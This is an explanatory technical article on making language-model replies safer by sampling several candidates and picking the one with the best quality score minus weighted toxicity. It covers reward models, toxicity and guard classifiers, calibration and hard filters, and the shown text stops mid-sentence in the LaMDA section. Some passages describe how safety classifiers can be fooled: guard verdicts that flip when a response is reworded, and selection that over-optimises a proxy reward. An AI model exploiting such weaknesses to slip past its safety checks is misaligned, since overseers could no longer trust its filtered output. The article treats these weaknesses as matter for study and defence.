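# Choosing among several model responses by helpfulness minus weighted toxicity

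## What the method does and where it came from

Choosing among several responses by helpfulness minus weighted toxicity is a way to make a language model's replies safer without altering the model that writes them, called the base model. A program asks the base model for several responses to one prompt. It scores each response for quality and toxicity, subtracts a multiple of the toxicity score from the quality score, and sends the user the response with the highest result. All of this happens at inference time, the stage between the arrival of the prompt and the reply.

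### Many responses from one prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ from the first word and produce quite different replies, perhaps one an answer and the other a refusal.

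A setting called temperature controls how much the responses vary. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so repeated requests return the same text and there is nothing to choose between. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The N responses to a prompt make up the candidate pool.

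### The two scores

The quality score, q, comes from a reward model, which is a model that learns from human preferences to give any response a number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe how to build one. Their labellers read a post from the website Reddit with two summaries of it and picked the better summary. The researchers then took a language model that could already summarise, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it so that the gap between two summaries' numbers would predict the labellers' choice:

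P(labeller prefers summary 1 to summary 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores the reward model gives the two summaries. Equal scores mean each summary has an even chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring summary a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. They released 64,832 comparisons. On a subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a reward model of this kind learns from judgements on which careful people disagree about a quarter of the time. Its score is a learned proxy for what people want. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking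 in Large Language Models*, show that selecting too strongly for a high proxy score can lower true quality, which is called overoptimisation.

The toxicity score, t, comes from a separate model, the toxicity classifier. Developers usually train it on texts that people have labeled as toxic or not, and it returns a number from 0 to 1, where higher is more toxic. Perspective API, a web service, is a common choice. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), which compares ways to rewrite toxic text, uses its toxicity attribute. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) uses Detoxify, another classifier, which scores six categories of toxicity separately. Broader guard models estimate whether a text is unsafe in other ways, such as by giving instructions for a crime.

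Much of the research on safe selection uses a cost model instead of a toxicity classifier. A cost model is built from human comparisons, like a reward model, but the labellers judge which of two responses is more harmful. Its output has no fixed range and can fall below zero, so in the results below, a penalty weight that suits a cost model won't necessarily suit a classifier whose scores stop at 1.

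### The composite score and an example

Best-of-N is the procedure of sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest score. In its ordinary form that score is the reward model's number alone, and the procedure has three steps: draw N responses from the base model, score each one, return the maximum. Nothing in these steps touches the base model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. The method described here keeps the procedure and changes the score to a composite,

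S = q − λt

where λ, the trade-off weight, is the number of quality points that one full unit of toxicity costs. The operator chooses it.

This example uses four candidate responses with invented scores, where quality is on a scale from 0 to 10. Candidate A is the most helpful and also the most toxic. B is somewhat less toxic. C is not toxic and is still useful. D is a refusal, which is not toxic but helps very little.

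| Candidate | q | t | S at λ = 2 | S at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 0.60 | 8.0 − 1.2 = 6.8 | 8.0 − 6.0 = 2.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 0.30 | 6.5 − 0.6 = 5.9 | 6.5 − 3.0 = 3.5 |
| C | 5.8 | 0.05 | 5.8 − 0.1 = 5.7 | 5.8 − 0.5 = 5.3 |
| D (refusal) | 2.0 | 0.01 | 2.0 − 0.02 = 1.98 | 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 |

At λ = 2 the selector returns A, and at λ = 10 it returns C. C scores 2.2 points lower than A on quality and 0.55 lower on toxicity. Multiplied by λ, the toxicity difference gives C an advantage of 1.1 points at λ = 2, which is too small to offset its lower quality, and 5.5 points at λ = 10, which is more than enough.

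At λ = 0 the toxicity score drops out and the selector is ordinary best-of-N on quality, so it returns A. When λ is very large, quality matters only if toxicity scores are almost equal. In this pool the selector ranks the refusal, D, above C once λ passes 95. At λ = 100, C scores 0.8 and D scores 1.0. Their toxicity scores differ by only 0.04, which is probably smaller than the error of most classifiers, so a high weight can reject a good answer for no real gain in safety.

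One published variant avoids that outcome. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) scores best-of-N candidates by reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds a limit d, so candidates within the limit get no penalty. If the pool has at least one such candidate and rewards are never negative, a λ of at least R/ε guarantees that the winner's cost is no more than d + ε, where R is the highest possible reward and ε is whatever small margin the operator will accept. On the scale of the example, with d = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, a λ of 200 is enough. C is exactly at the limit, so it keeps its 5.8 and beats the refusal however large λ grows. The guarantee applies only to the measured cost, so a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless gets no penalty.

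The guarantee also fails when every candidate is over the limit. No choice of weight can fix this, because the selector can only return something the base model wrote. *Beyond a Global Norm* describes this as the main limitation of its own re-ranking method, which ignores quality and picks the candidate whose six toxicity scores are closest to a target set for the individual user.

### Where it came from

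Best-of-N with a learned reward is older than the toxicity penalty. Later researchers usually trace it to Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries and to *WebGPT* (2021), in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions after browsing the web. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one their reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When that model was instead trained further by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the original model's only 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection did better because each attempt could visit different websites, and the reward model could judge the results afterward. That advantage may not carry over to a chatbot that answers from memory.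 Their reward model also gave each answer a single overall score, with no separate term for harm.

The separation of helpfulness from harm came from work on retraining. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, adjusts a model's weights so that responses with a high reward become more likely. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm, then retrained the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. The standard way to handle such a limit is to subtract a weighted penalty from the objective. The weight is called the Lagrange multiplier and is usually written λ. Training therefore already used the subtraction before anyone in this line of work applied it to a pool of finished responses. Two dialogue systems from 2022, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow,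 had also used separate quality and safety scores to choose among sampled replies, but each combined the scores in its own way.

By February 2025, the subtraction had been applied to best-of-N. Ji and colleagues used it to provide a fair comparison for InferenceGuard, their method for checking safety while a response is being generated. They scored each best-of-N candidate as c_task + λC_safety, with λ = 5, and kept the one with the lowest total. Their task cost is the reward with its sign reversed, so this gives the same ranking as reward minus λ times safety cost. They describe the approach as an adaptation of existing methods. On Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, choosing among 100 candidates raised the share of replies within their safety budget from 29.5% to 48.2%, while average reward fell from 6.15 to 5.35. InferenceGuard kept 91.0% of replies within the budget in the same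 test.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the score as r − λc and add a way to calibrate λ from a limit on average cost. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar weighted sum in different notation. It ranks candidates by α times a bias score plus (1 − α) times a utility score, where a higher bias score means less bias. Dividing by 1 − α leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the bias score a weight of α/(1 − α), so at α = 0.8 the bias score counts four times as much as the utility score.

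Weights from different papers are not directly comparable because each depends on the pair of scoring models used. Chittepu and colleagues arrive at about 0.6 for one model, while Ji and colleagues use 5. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* also ranks texts by a weighted mix. It leaves both measures on their original scales and cautions that the weight does not correct for differences in how widely they vary.

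### Selecting instead of retraining

Selection is practical because requirements change often, and it lets an operator meet new ones without retraining the model. Chittepu and colleagues point out that an operator who relies on training may have to repeat it for each application or user population, and again when the safety rules change. With selection, a children's tutoring service and a tool for novelists can share one base model and differ only in λ, the weight on toxicity. Ji and colleagues add that the parts are modular, so an operator can replace the reward model without changing the rest. The program can also keep every candidate with its two scores, so that auditors or anyone else can recompute its choice.

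The base model needs no retraining, but someone still has to train the reward model and the classifier, or find existing ones that suit the task.

Best-of-N with a single reward also has theoretical support. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show that it gives essentially the same results as RLHF with a particular order-preserving change to the reward. They also show that it gives the best possible trade-off between how often its responses beat the base model's and how far its response distribution drifts from the base model's.

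Experiments with two objectives are less favorable to selection. Chittepu and colleagues compared selection with retraining on 1,024 test prompts, using 3-billion-parameter models. For their Llama model, best-of-N with a calibrated λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the weights. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler retraining method, and about as harmless. Full Safe RLHF did better than either, whether responses were scored by separate reward and cost models or by GPT-4o-mini. This evidence suggests that an operator who has one fixed policy and the means to train for it would get better results by training.

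Selection adds computation to every reply. A pool of N candidates takes N generations and, with two separate scoring models, 2N scorings, so the four-candidate example needs four generations and eight scorings per reply. Ji and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds per reply for Alpaca-7B alone, 29 seconds with 100 candidates and 145 seconds with 500, or 0.29 seconds per candidate at both pool sizes. Running candidates in parallel shortens the wait but uses just as much computation. The user also cannot watch the reply appear word by word, because the selector needs complete responses before it can compare them.

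Some methods avoid part of this computation. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* uses a single judge that returns both scores at once, which takes N calls instead of the 2N needed with two models. When choosing only the next token, its method also gets all the candidates from one pass through the model, but this doesn't work for whole responses. Gui and colleagues train a model to imitate the output of best-of-N, so that it needs to generate only one response. Applied to the composite score, this would fix λ at training time, so it could no longer be adjusted for each deployment.

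## Sampling the candidates and scoring them

A selector can only return a response that is in its pool, so the operator must first decide how many candidates to draw and how varied to make them. Suppose 80% of the base model's responses to a prompt are toxic. Because the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of N candidates is non-toxic is 1 − 0.8^N, which is about 0.83 for a pool of 8 and 0.97 for a pool of 16.

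### How many candidates to draw

A non-toxic candidate may still be useless. If three-quarters of the non-toxic responses to this prompt are refusals, only 5% of draws are both harmless and helpful, and a pool of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% of draws are both, the operator needs about 300 candidates for a 95% chance of getting one.

Averaging the share of toxic responses over many prompts can be misleading. If half of an operator's prompts draw toxic responses 60% of the time and the other half draw them every time, pools of 16 will contain a non-toxic response for almost all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of prompts overall. An estimate based on the average share of 80% would be 97%. It is safer to sample a few hundred responses to each of the hardest prompts and work out N from the separate shares.

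Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study the same dependence in general terms. A selector needs more samples when the base model gives less probability to the responses that a better model would favour. They also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate against the base model, if the reward model usually agrees with true preferences about pairs of ordinary responses. If N is too large, the selector tends to pick responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

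Temperature changes the shares of toxic and non-toxic candidates. The program divides the model's numbers for the possible next tokens by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more even and a low one exaggerates their differences. Suppose, as a simplification, that the first word settles whether a response is toxic, and that at temperature 1 the model chooses a toxic first word with 80% probability. At temperature 0.5, the odds of a toxic response go from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and a pool of 8 has only a 38% chance of including a non-toxic candidate. At temperature 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the chance of having a non-toxic candidate rises to 96%.

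But high temperatures also make every later word less predictable, so the pool contains more mistakes and nonsense. On prompts where the model's usual reply is harmless, they make toxic responses more likely. By the same arithmetic, a 20% chance of a toxic opening becomes 33% at temperature 2. An operator can compare two or three temperatures by the share of responses that are both harmless and helpful, since that share determines N.

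### How far selection moves the output

Drawing more candidates makes the selector's responses less like the base model's. Researchers measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under selection to its probability under the base model, then average over the responses the selector returns. The divergence is 0 if selection changes nothing, and a low value is some assurance that the model has kept its other abilities.

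For best-of-N there is a simple formula:

KL ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

With natural logarithms, the limit is about 1.84 at N = 16. The formula can be derived from ranks. Let u be the fraction of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, the probability density at u is N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all fall below it. The log ratio of the two densities is therefore log N + (N−1)·log u. The average of log u for the winning response is −1/N, so the average log ratio is log N − (N−1)/N.

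This value is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, although many earlier papers treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-N returns the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing without limit as N increases. The difference is small when every response is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is about 0.005 at N = 16 and δ = 1/100,000. As Gui and colleagues note, individual responses from a language model usually have very low probabilities, so the true divergence is close to the bound. A model that often gives the same stock refusal, word for word, would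 be an exception.

The formula holds whatever the score measures, so it applies to q − λt as well as to q alone. The trade-off weight λ determines which responses become more likely, but no response can become more than N times as likely as it was before selection.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected response beats a single draw from the base model at most N/(N+1) of the time. "Beats" here means having a higher selection score, so the figure doesn't measure whether a person would also think the response is better. The table lists these two limits with the chance of finding an acceptable candidate.

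| | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an acceptable candidate, if 20% of draws are acceptable | 59% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| The same, if 5% are acceptable | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| The same, if 1% are acceptable | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| Upper limit on KL divergence | 0.64 | 1.20 | 1.84 | 3.17 |
| Upper limit on win rate over one draw | 80% | 89% | 94% | 98% |

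Going from 16 to 64 candidates quadruples the compute and helps very little on the easier prompts, but it helps a lot when acceptable responses are rare. A system can therefore draw 8 candidates for every prompt and draw more only when all 8 have high toxicity scores.

### What the classifiers detect

Each candidate's toxicity score depends on what the classifier's developers trained it to find. Some classifiers estimate how rude or abusive a short comment is. Guard models estimate whether a message breaks a written safety policy.

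Perspective API belongs to the first kind. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 to score online comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Under the looser instructions given to its labellers, a comment was toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave. Perspective also returns scores for threats, insults, identity attacks, profanity and severe toxicity.

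These origins cause problems when Perspective scores a chatbot's reply. Perspective receives the reply without the prompt, and a courteous explanation of how to commit a crime can get a low toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation. In a selector, a long reply with abuse in its last paragraph would then get the same toxicity score as its polite opening. An operator can reduce this problem by scoring a reply in pieces and keeping the highest score.

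Detoxify is an open model that operators can download. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so its definition of toxicity is largely the same as Perspective's. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Both tools also have difficulty with dialects and with abuse that contains no abusive words.

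A guard model is usually a language model fine-tuned to judge conversations. Meta's Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, followed by the conversation, and generates a verdict of safe or unsafe. Operators can change the policy by rewriting the list. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that the model scored 0.953 out of 1 for classifying responses on the paper's own test set, compared with 0.699 for Perspective. That comparison favours Llama Guard because the test set follows the policy it learned. On ToxicChat, a dataset that none of the compared tools had trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and Perspective scored 0.532.

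Google's ShieldGemma covers four types of harm: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports that the model beats Llama Guard by 10.8% on public benchmarks. However, in an outside test on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found accuracies of 47.7% for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, 72.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 80.8% for IBM's Granite Guardian. Some of ShieldGemma's deficit is probably due to a difference in policy, because BeaverTails includes kinds of harm outside its four types. An operator would have the same problem with any guard whose policy doesn't match the application.

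Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a third verdict, "controversial", for cases where reasonable policies differ. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, Qwen3Guard's generative version also labels the category of harm and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label lets an operator count how many pools contain no harmless responses except refusals. A second version classifies a response token by token as the model generates it.

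The operator has to decide how much to penalize a response that the guard model labels "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a strict mode, which counts such cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. It reports F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a multilingual set of prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version scored higher in strict mode in every language, and in one language it scored 84.8 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode. A selector could count a controversial response as t = 0.5, which at λ = 4 subtracts 2 points from its quality score. The choice of 0.5 is a policy decision, and changing it can change which response is selected.

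To convert the guard's verdict of safe or unsafe into a score between 0 and 1, the program takes the guard's raw scores (logits) for the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" and applies the softmax function to those two alone. The result for "unsafe" is t. This requires access to the logits, which closed services often don't provide.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Any selector that calls Perspective needs a new classifier by then.

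Hartmann and colleagues argue that the service was already a poor standard for research. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users keep an old version, and it announced only some of the changes. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also reordered the 37 models in a public toxicity ranking. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to recompute the old scores.

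For a selector, a silent update to the toxicity classifier has the same effect as changing λ. In the earlier example, candidate A has a quality of 8.0 and a toxicity score of 0.60, and candidate C has 5.8 and 0.05. At λ = 5, C wins by 5.55 to 5.0. If a new version of the classifier halves every toxicity score, A gets 6.5 and C gets about 5.7, so the selector now returns the most toxic response in the pool, even though the responses, the reward model and λ haven't changed. A weight tuned on one classifier version therefore doesn't carry over to another version, let alone to a different product.

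Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and regularly rescoring a control set of texts. The operator of a selector can do the same, and has to set λ again if the control scores change. Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. They warn that OpenAI's moderation service has the same weakness as Perspective, because the model behind its "latest" label can change. With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the policy prompt also affects the scores, so it needs a version number too. To help with comparisons after the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. An operator who can obtain the texts could run a new classifier on them and compare the scores.

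### The quality score's offset and units

The reward model's arbitrary zero point also affects how its scores can be used. Most reward models learn from the Bradley–Terry model, the same preference formula that Stiennon and colleagues used. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this formula assumes each item has a hidden strength, and that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with a probability equal to item 1's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. An item's reward r is the logarithm of its strength.

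The zero point can even differ from one prompt to the next. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. It also doesn't change how subtraction ranks the candidates, since all their composite scores shift by the same amount.

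A nonlinear rule doesn't have this protection. Suppose the selector multiplied quality by 1 − t instead of subtracting. In the earlier example, A would score 8.0 × 0.40 = 3.2 and C would score 5.8 × 0.95 = 5.5, so C would win. If the reward model had scored all four responses 6 points lower, A would score 2.0 × 0.40 = 0.8 and C would score −0.2 × 0.95 = −0.19. A would then win, although the differences between the quality scores hadn't changed. A fixed minimum, such as "discard anything with a quality below 3", is also sensitive to such shifts. Wang and colleagues, who combine rewards through a log-sigmoid function, first subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt so that the offset cancels.

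The offset also matters when a program compares scores across prompts, for example to send the prompts with the lowest winning scores to a human. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the offset, but it can make these comparisons less accurate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with six reward models, using each to select the highest-scoring 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting the average didn't change the order within each prompt, but it lowered the mean human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. In practice, a prompt's average reward carries some information about how good its responses are, even though Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine that average.

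The scale of q matters even within one prompt. Doubling every quality score gives 2q − λt, which ranks candidates the same way as q − (λ/2)t, so the toxicity penalty has half its former effect. Ordinary best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it uses a single reward, and multiplying that reward by a positive number doesn't change which response scores highest. An operator who replaces the reward model should therefore compare the spread of the old and new scores on the same responses before reusing λ.

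Bradley–Terry rewards offer one way to interpret λ. At λ = 2, a response with t = 1 needs a quality lead of 2, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 88%, to tie with a response with t = 0. At λ = 10, it needs a lead of 10, which corresponds to more than 99.99%.

### Probabilities and logits

The formula can use the toxicity score as a probability, t, or as its logit, log(t/(1 − t)), which has no upper or lower limit. The two forms penalise the same texts very differently.

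| Toxicity scores of two candidates | Difference as probabilities | Difference as logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.3 |

A selector that uses toxicity probabilities barely distinguishes a response at 0.99 from one at 0.999, which can be a drawback when every candidate is toxic and the operator wants the least bad one. Logits separate these two responses, but they separate 0.001 from 0.01 by just as much. Responses at 0.001 and 0.01 are both almost certainly harmless, yet at λ = 1 the second would lose 2.3 more points of quality than the first. A selector that uses logits could avoid this by raising every probability below some floor, say 0.05, to that floor.

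Penalizing logits works better than penalizing probabilities when the prompt itself affects the score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, gave guard models a response that consisted of a single space. Llama Guard 3's average probability that this response was safe was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. All the candidates in a pool share one prompt, so if an unsafe prompt adds the same amount to every candidate's logit, the differences between their logit penalties stay the same. The differences between probabilities can still change. Two candidates at 0.20 and 0.50 differ by 0.30, but adding 3 to both logits moves them to 0.83 and 0.95, which differ by only 0.12. A penalty on probabilities would then separate candidates less on dangerous prompts than on ordinary ones.

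### Whether the classifier's probabilities are accurate

The choice between the two forms also depends on how far the numbers can be trusted. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are unsafe. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a guard gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and 80 are right, that group's gap is 15 percentage points.

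Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. They consider an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% poor. When the models judged responses, the average ECE ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built for the HarmBench safety benchmark, with Llama Guard 3 at 24.0%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

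Toxicity scores this close to 0 or 1 make subtraction behave much like a hard filter, which discards candidates over a toxicity limit before ranking the rest by quality. Candidates near 0 lose almost nothing, and candidates near 1 lose almost the full λ. As long as λ is larger than the widest quality gap in the pool, its exact value hardly matters. The operator may believe that λ sets a fine trade-off when the classifier is effectively making a yes-or-no decision, often with more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

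Calibration also depends on which model wrote the text. On responses to jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% when the base model was Qwen and 39.4% when it was Zephyr. Some groups of responses were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an operator who changes the base model should recheck the classifier's calibration.

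One common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's logits by a constant chosen on labelled examples. This constant is unrelated to the sampling temperature. When Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling on classifiers judging responses, average ECE fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for Llama Guard and from 24.0% to 22.0% for Llama Guard 3, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. They chose the constant on one dataset and applied it to all the others, so a constant fitted to the operator's own data might do better.

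Temperature scaling preserves the order of toxicity scores but changes the distances between them, which can change which response is selected. Dividing the classifier's logits by 2 moves 0.99 to 0.91 and 0.90 to 0.75, widening the gap from 0.09 to 0.16. At λ = 10, the difference in penalty grows from 0.9 to 1.6 points of quality. The operator therefore has to calibrate the classifier before setting λ.

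Newer guards may be better calibrated from the start. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) argues that training a guard to predict a single verdict token encourages it to rely on a few telling phrases. The paper's LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the response and measures how well it can reconstruct them when the label is "unsafe" and again when it is "safe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit of t. The paper reports an ECE of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. The method has to run the model several times under each label, and a selector would have to repeat this for every candidate in the pool.

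Good average calibration doesn't guarantee sensible score differences between candidates for the same prompt. Pinneri and Louizos give an example of a guard that gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. The corresponding toxicity scores are 0.02 and 0.59, so at λ = 10 the second refusal would lose 5.7 more points than the first.

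They then tested this more widely by having a small language model paraphrase responses and checking whether any paraphrase changed the guard's verdict. Llama Guard 3's verdict changed for 0.25% of responses it had confidently scored as safe, 83% of those it had scored between 0.25 and 0.75, and 50% of those it had confidently scored as unsafe. The same small model judged which paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct. Even so, mid-range toxicity scores seem to depend heavily on wording, and in that range a modest change in t is also most likely to change which of two candidates is chosen. Training the guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score reduced Llama Guard 3's average rate of changed verdicts from 44.5% to 24.7%. It also lowered calibration error by up to 40% across the guards tested, although they weren't trained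 for calibration.

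## Combining the two scores into one ranking

The simplest way to rank candidates by both quality q and toxicity t is the composite score S = q − λt, where λ is the weight on toxicity. Its main weakness is that some reasonable candidates can't rank first at any value of λ.

### What subtraction returns

In the earlier example, candidate A has q = 8.0 and t = 0.60, B has 6.5 and 0.30, C has 5.8 and 0.05, and D, the refusal, has 2.0 and 0.01. Two candidates tie when λ equals the difference in their quality divided by the difference in their toxicity. For A and C that is 2.2/0.55 = 4, and for C and D it is 3.8/0.04 = 95. The selector therefore returns A when λ is below 4, C when it is between 4 and 95, and D when it is above 95.

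B never ranks first, because it beats A only if λ is more than 1.5/0.30 = 5 and beats C only if λ is less than 0.7/0.25 = 2.8. It comes closest at λ = 4, where A and C both score 5.6 and B scores 5.3. Yet B is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. An operator who finds A too toxic and C not helpful enough might well want B.

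On a graph with toxicity on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis, all points with the same composite score lie on a straight line with slope λ, and a higher line means a higher score. The winner is the first candidate that a line of slope λ touches as it is lowered from above. For any slope, the line touches A or C before B, because B's quality is 6.5 and the line through C and A has a quality of 6.8 at B's toxicity of 0.30. If B's quality were 7.0, it would win for every λ between about 3.3 and 4.8.

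Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation for any number of scores in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. A weighted sum finds only the Pareto-optimal points on the outer edge of the set, called its convex hull, so trying more values of λ can't make B win. *CRAFT* (2026), which searches for prompts that are both effective and short, credits the proof to Das and Dennis in 1997.

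In some problems, changing the weight does reach every Pareto-optimal solution. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for this and shows that one common form of reinforcement learning meets the main one, which is that the problem can be rewritten so that every objective is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped. This is possible in training because a model can learn to give different responses with different probabilities. A model that returned A five times in eleven and C the other six would have an average toxicity of 0.30 and an average quality of 6.8, which is better than B. A selector that returns one response from a finite pool can't average in this way, and a user who receives A gets a response with a toxicity of 0.60 whatever the average is.

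### The effect of raising λ

For a given pool, raising λ never raises the winner's toxicity score, and it never raises the winner's quality score either. The proof takes a few lines. Let λ₁ be smaller than λ₂, with neither below zero. Call the winner's scores q₁ and t₁ at the lower weight and q₂ and t₂ at the higher one. Each winner scores at least as high as the other at its own weight:

q₁ − λ₁t₁ ≥ q₂ − λ₁t₂

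q₂ − λ₂t₂ ≥ q₁ − λ₂t₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the quality scores and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(t₁ − t₂) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, t₂ is at most t₁. The first inequality then gives q₁ − q₂ ≥ λ₁(t₁ − t₂) ≥ 0, so q₂ is at most q₁.

The proof holds for any scores, even a poor classifier's, but it covers only measured toxicity. It also requires the pool of candidates to stay the same. An auditor who raises λ and draws new candidates may get a more toxic response by chance, so a fair comparison reuses the stored candidates.

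The selected response changes only at certain values of λ. An operator who tries λ = 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 gets A once, C nine times and D once. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar problem when solutions vary continuously. Evenly spaced weights produce clusters of similar trade-offs, because the solution changes quickly at some weights and hardly at all at others. They therefore space the weights by how much the solution changes. With a stored pool, an operator can compute the tie points, here 4 and 95, and check one λ in each of the intervals they separate.

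### Hard filters

A hard filter with a toxicity limit of 0.35 removes A and returns B, the highest-quality candidate left. It returns A with a limit of 0.60 or more, C with a limit from 0.05 up to 0.30, and D with a limit from 0.01 up to 0.05. Every Pareto-optimal candidate in a pool wins at some limit. *DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing responses under a risk constraint, proves a converse for finite pools, that the winner under a limit is Pareto-optimal. For a hard filter, this holds only if the program breaks ties in quality in favour of the less toxic candidate.

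A filter also doesn't depend on the units of the quality score, so an operator can replace the reward model without adjusting the toxicity limit.

The drawback is the abrupt change at the limit. With a limit of 0.35, a candidate at 0.34 gets no penalty and a candidate at 0.36 can't win however good it is. Pinneri and Louizos found that scores in this middle range often change when someone rewords a response, so a candidate near the limit may pass or fail because of its wording. The filter also ignores differences below the limit. It ranks B above C for 0.7 points of quality, even though B's toxicity score is six times as high. And as pools grow, they contain more toxic responses that the classifier wrongly passes.

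Google's LaMDA used a hard filter. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, first removed candidates whose predicted safety was below a threshold. They then ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

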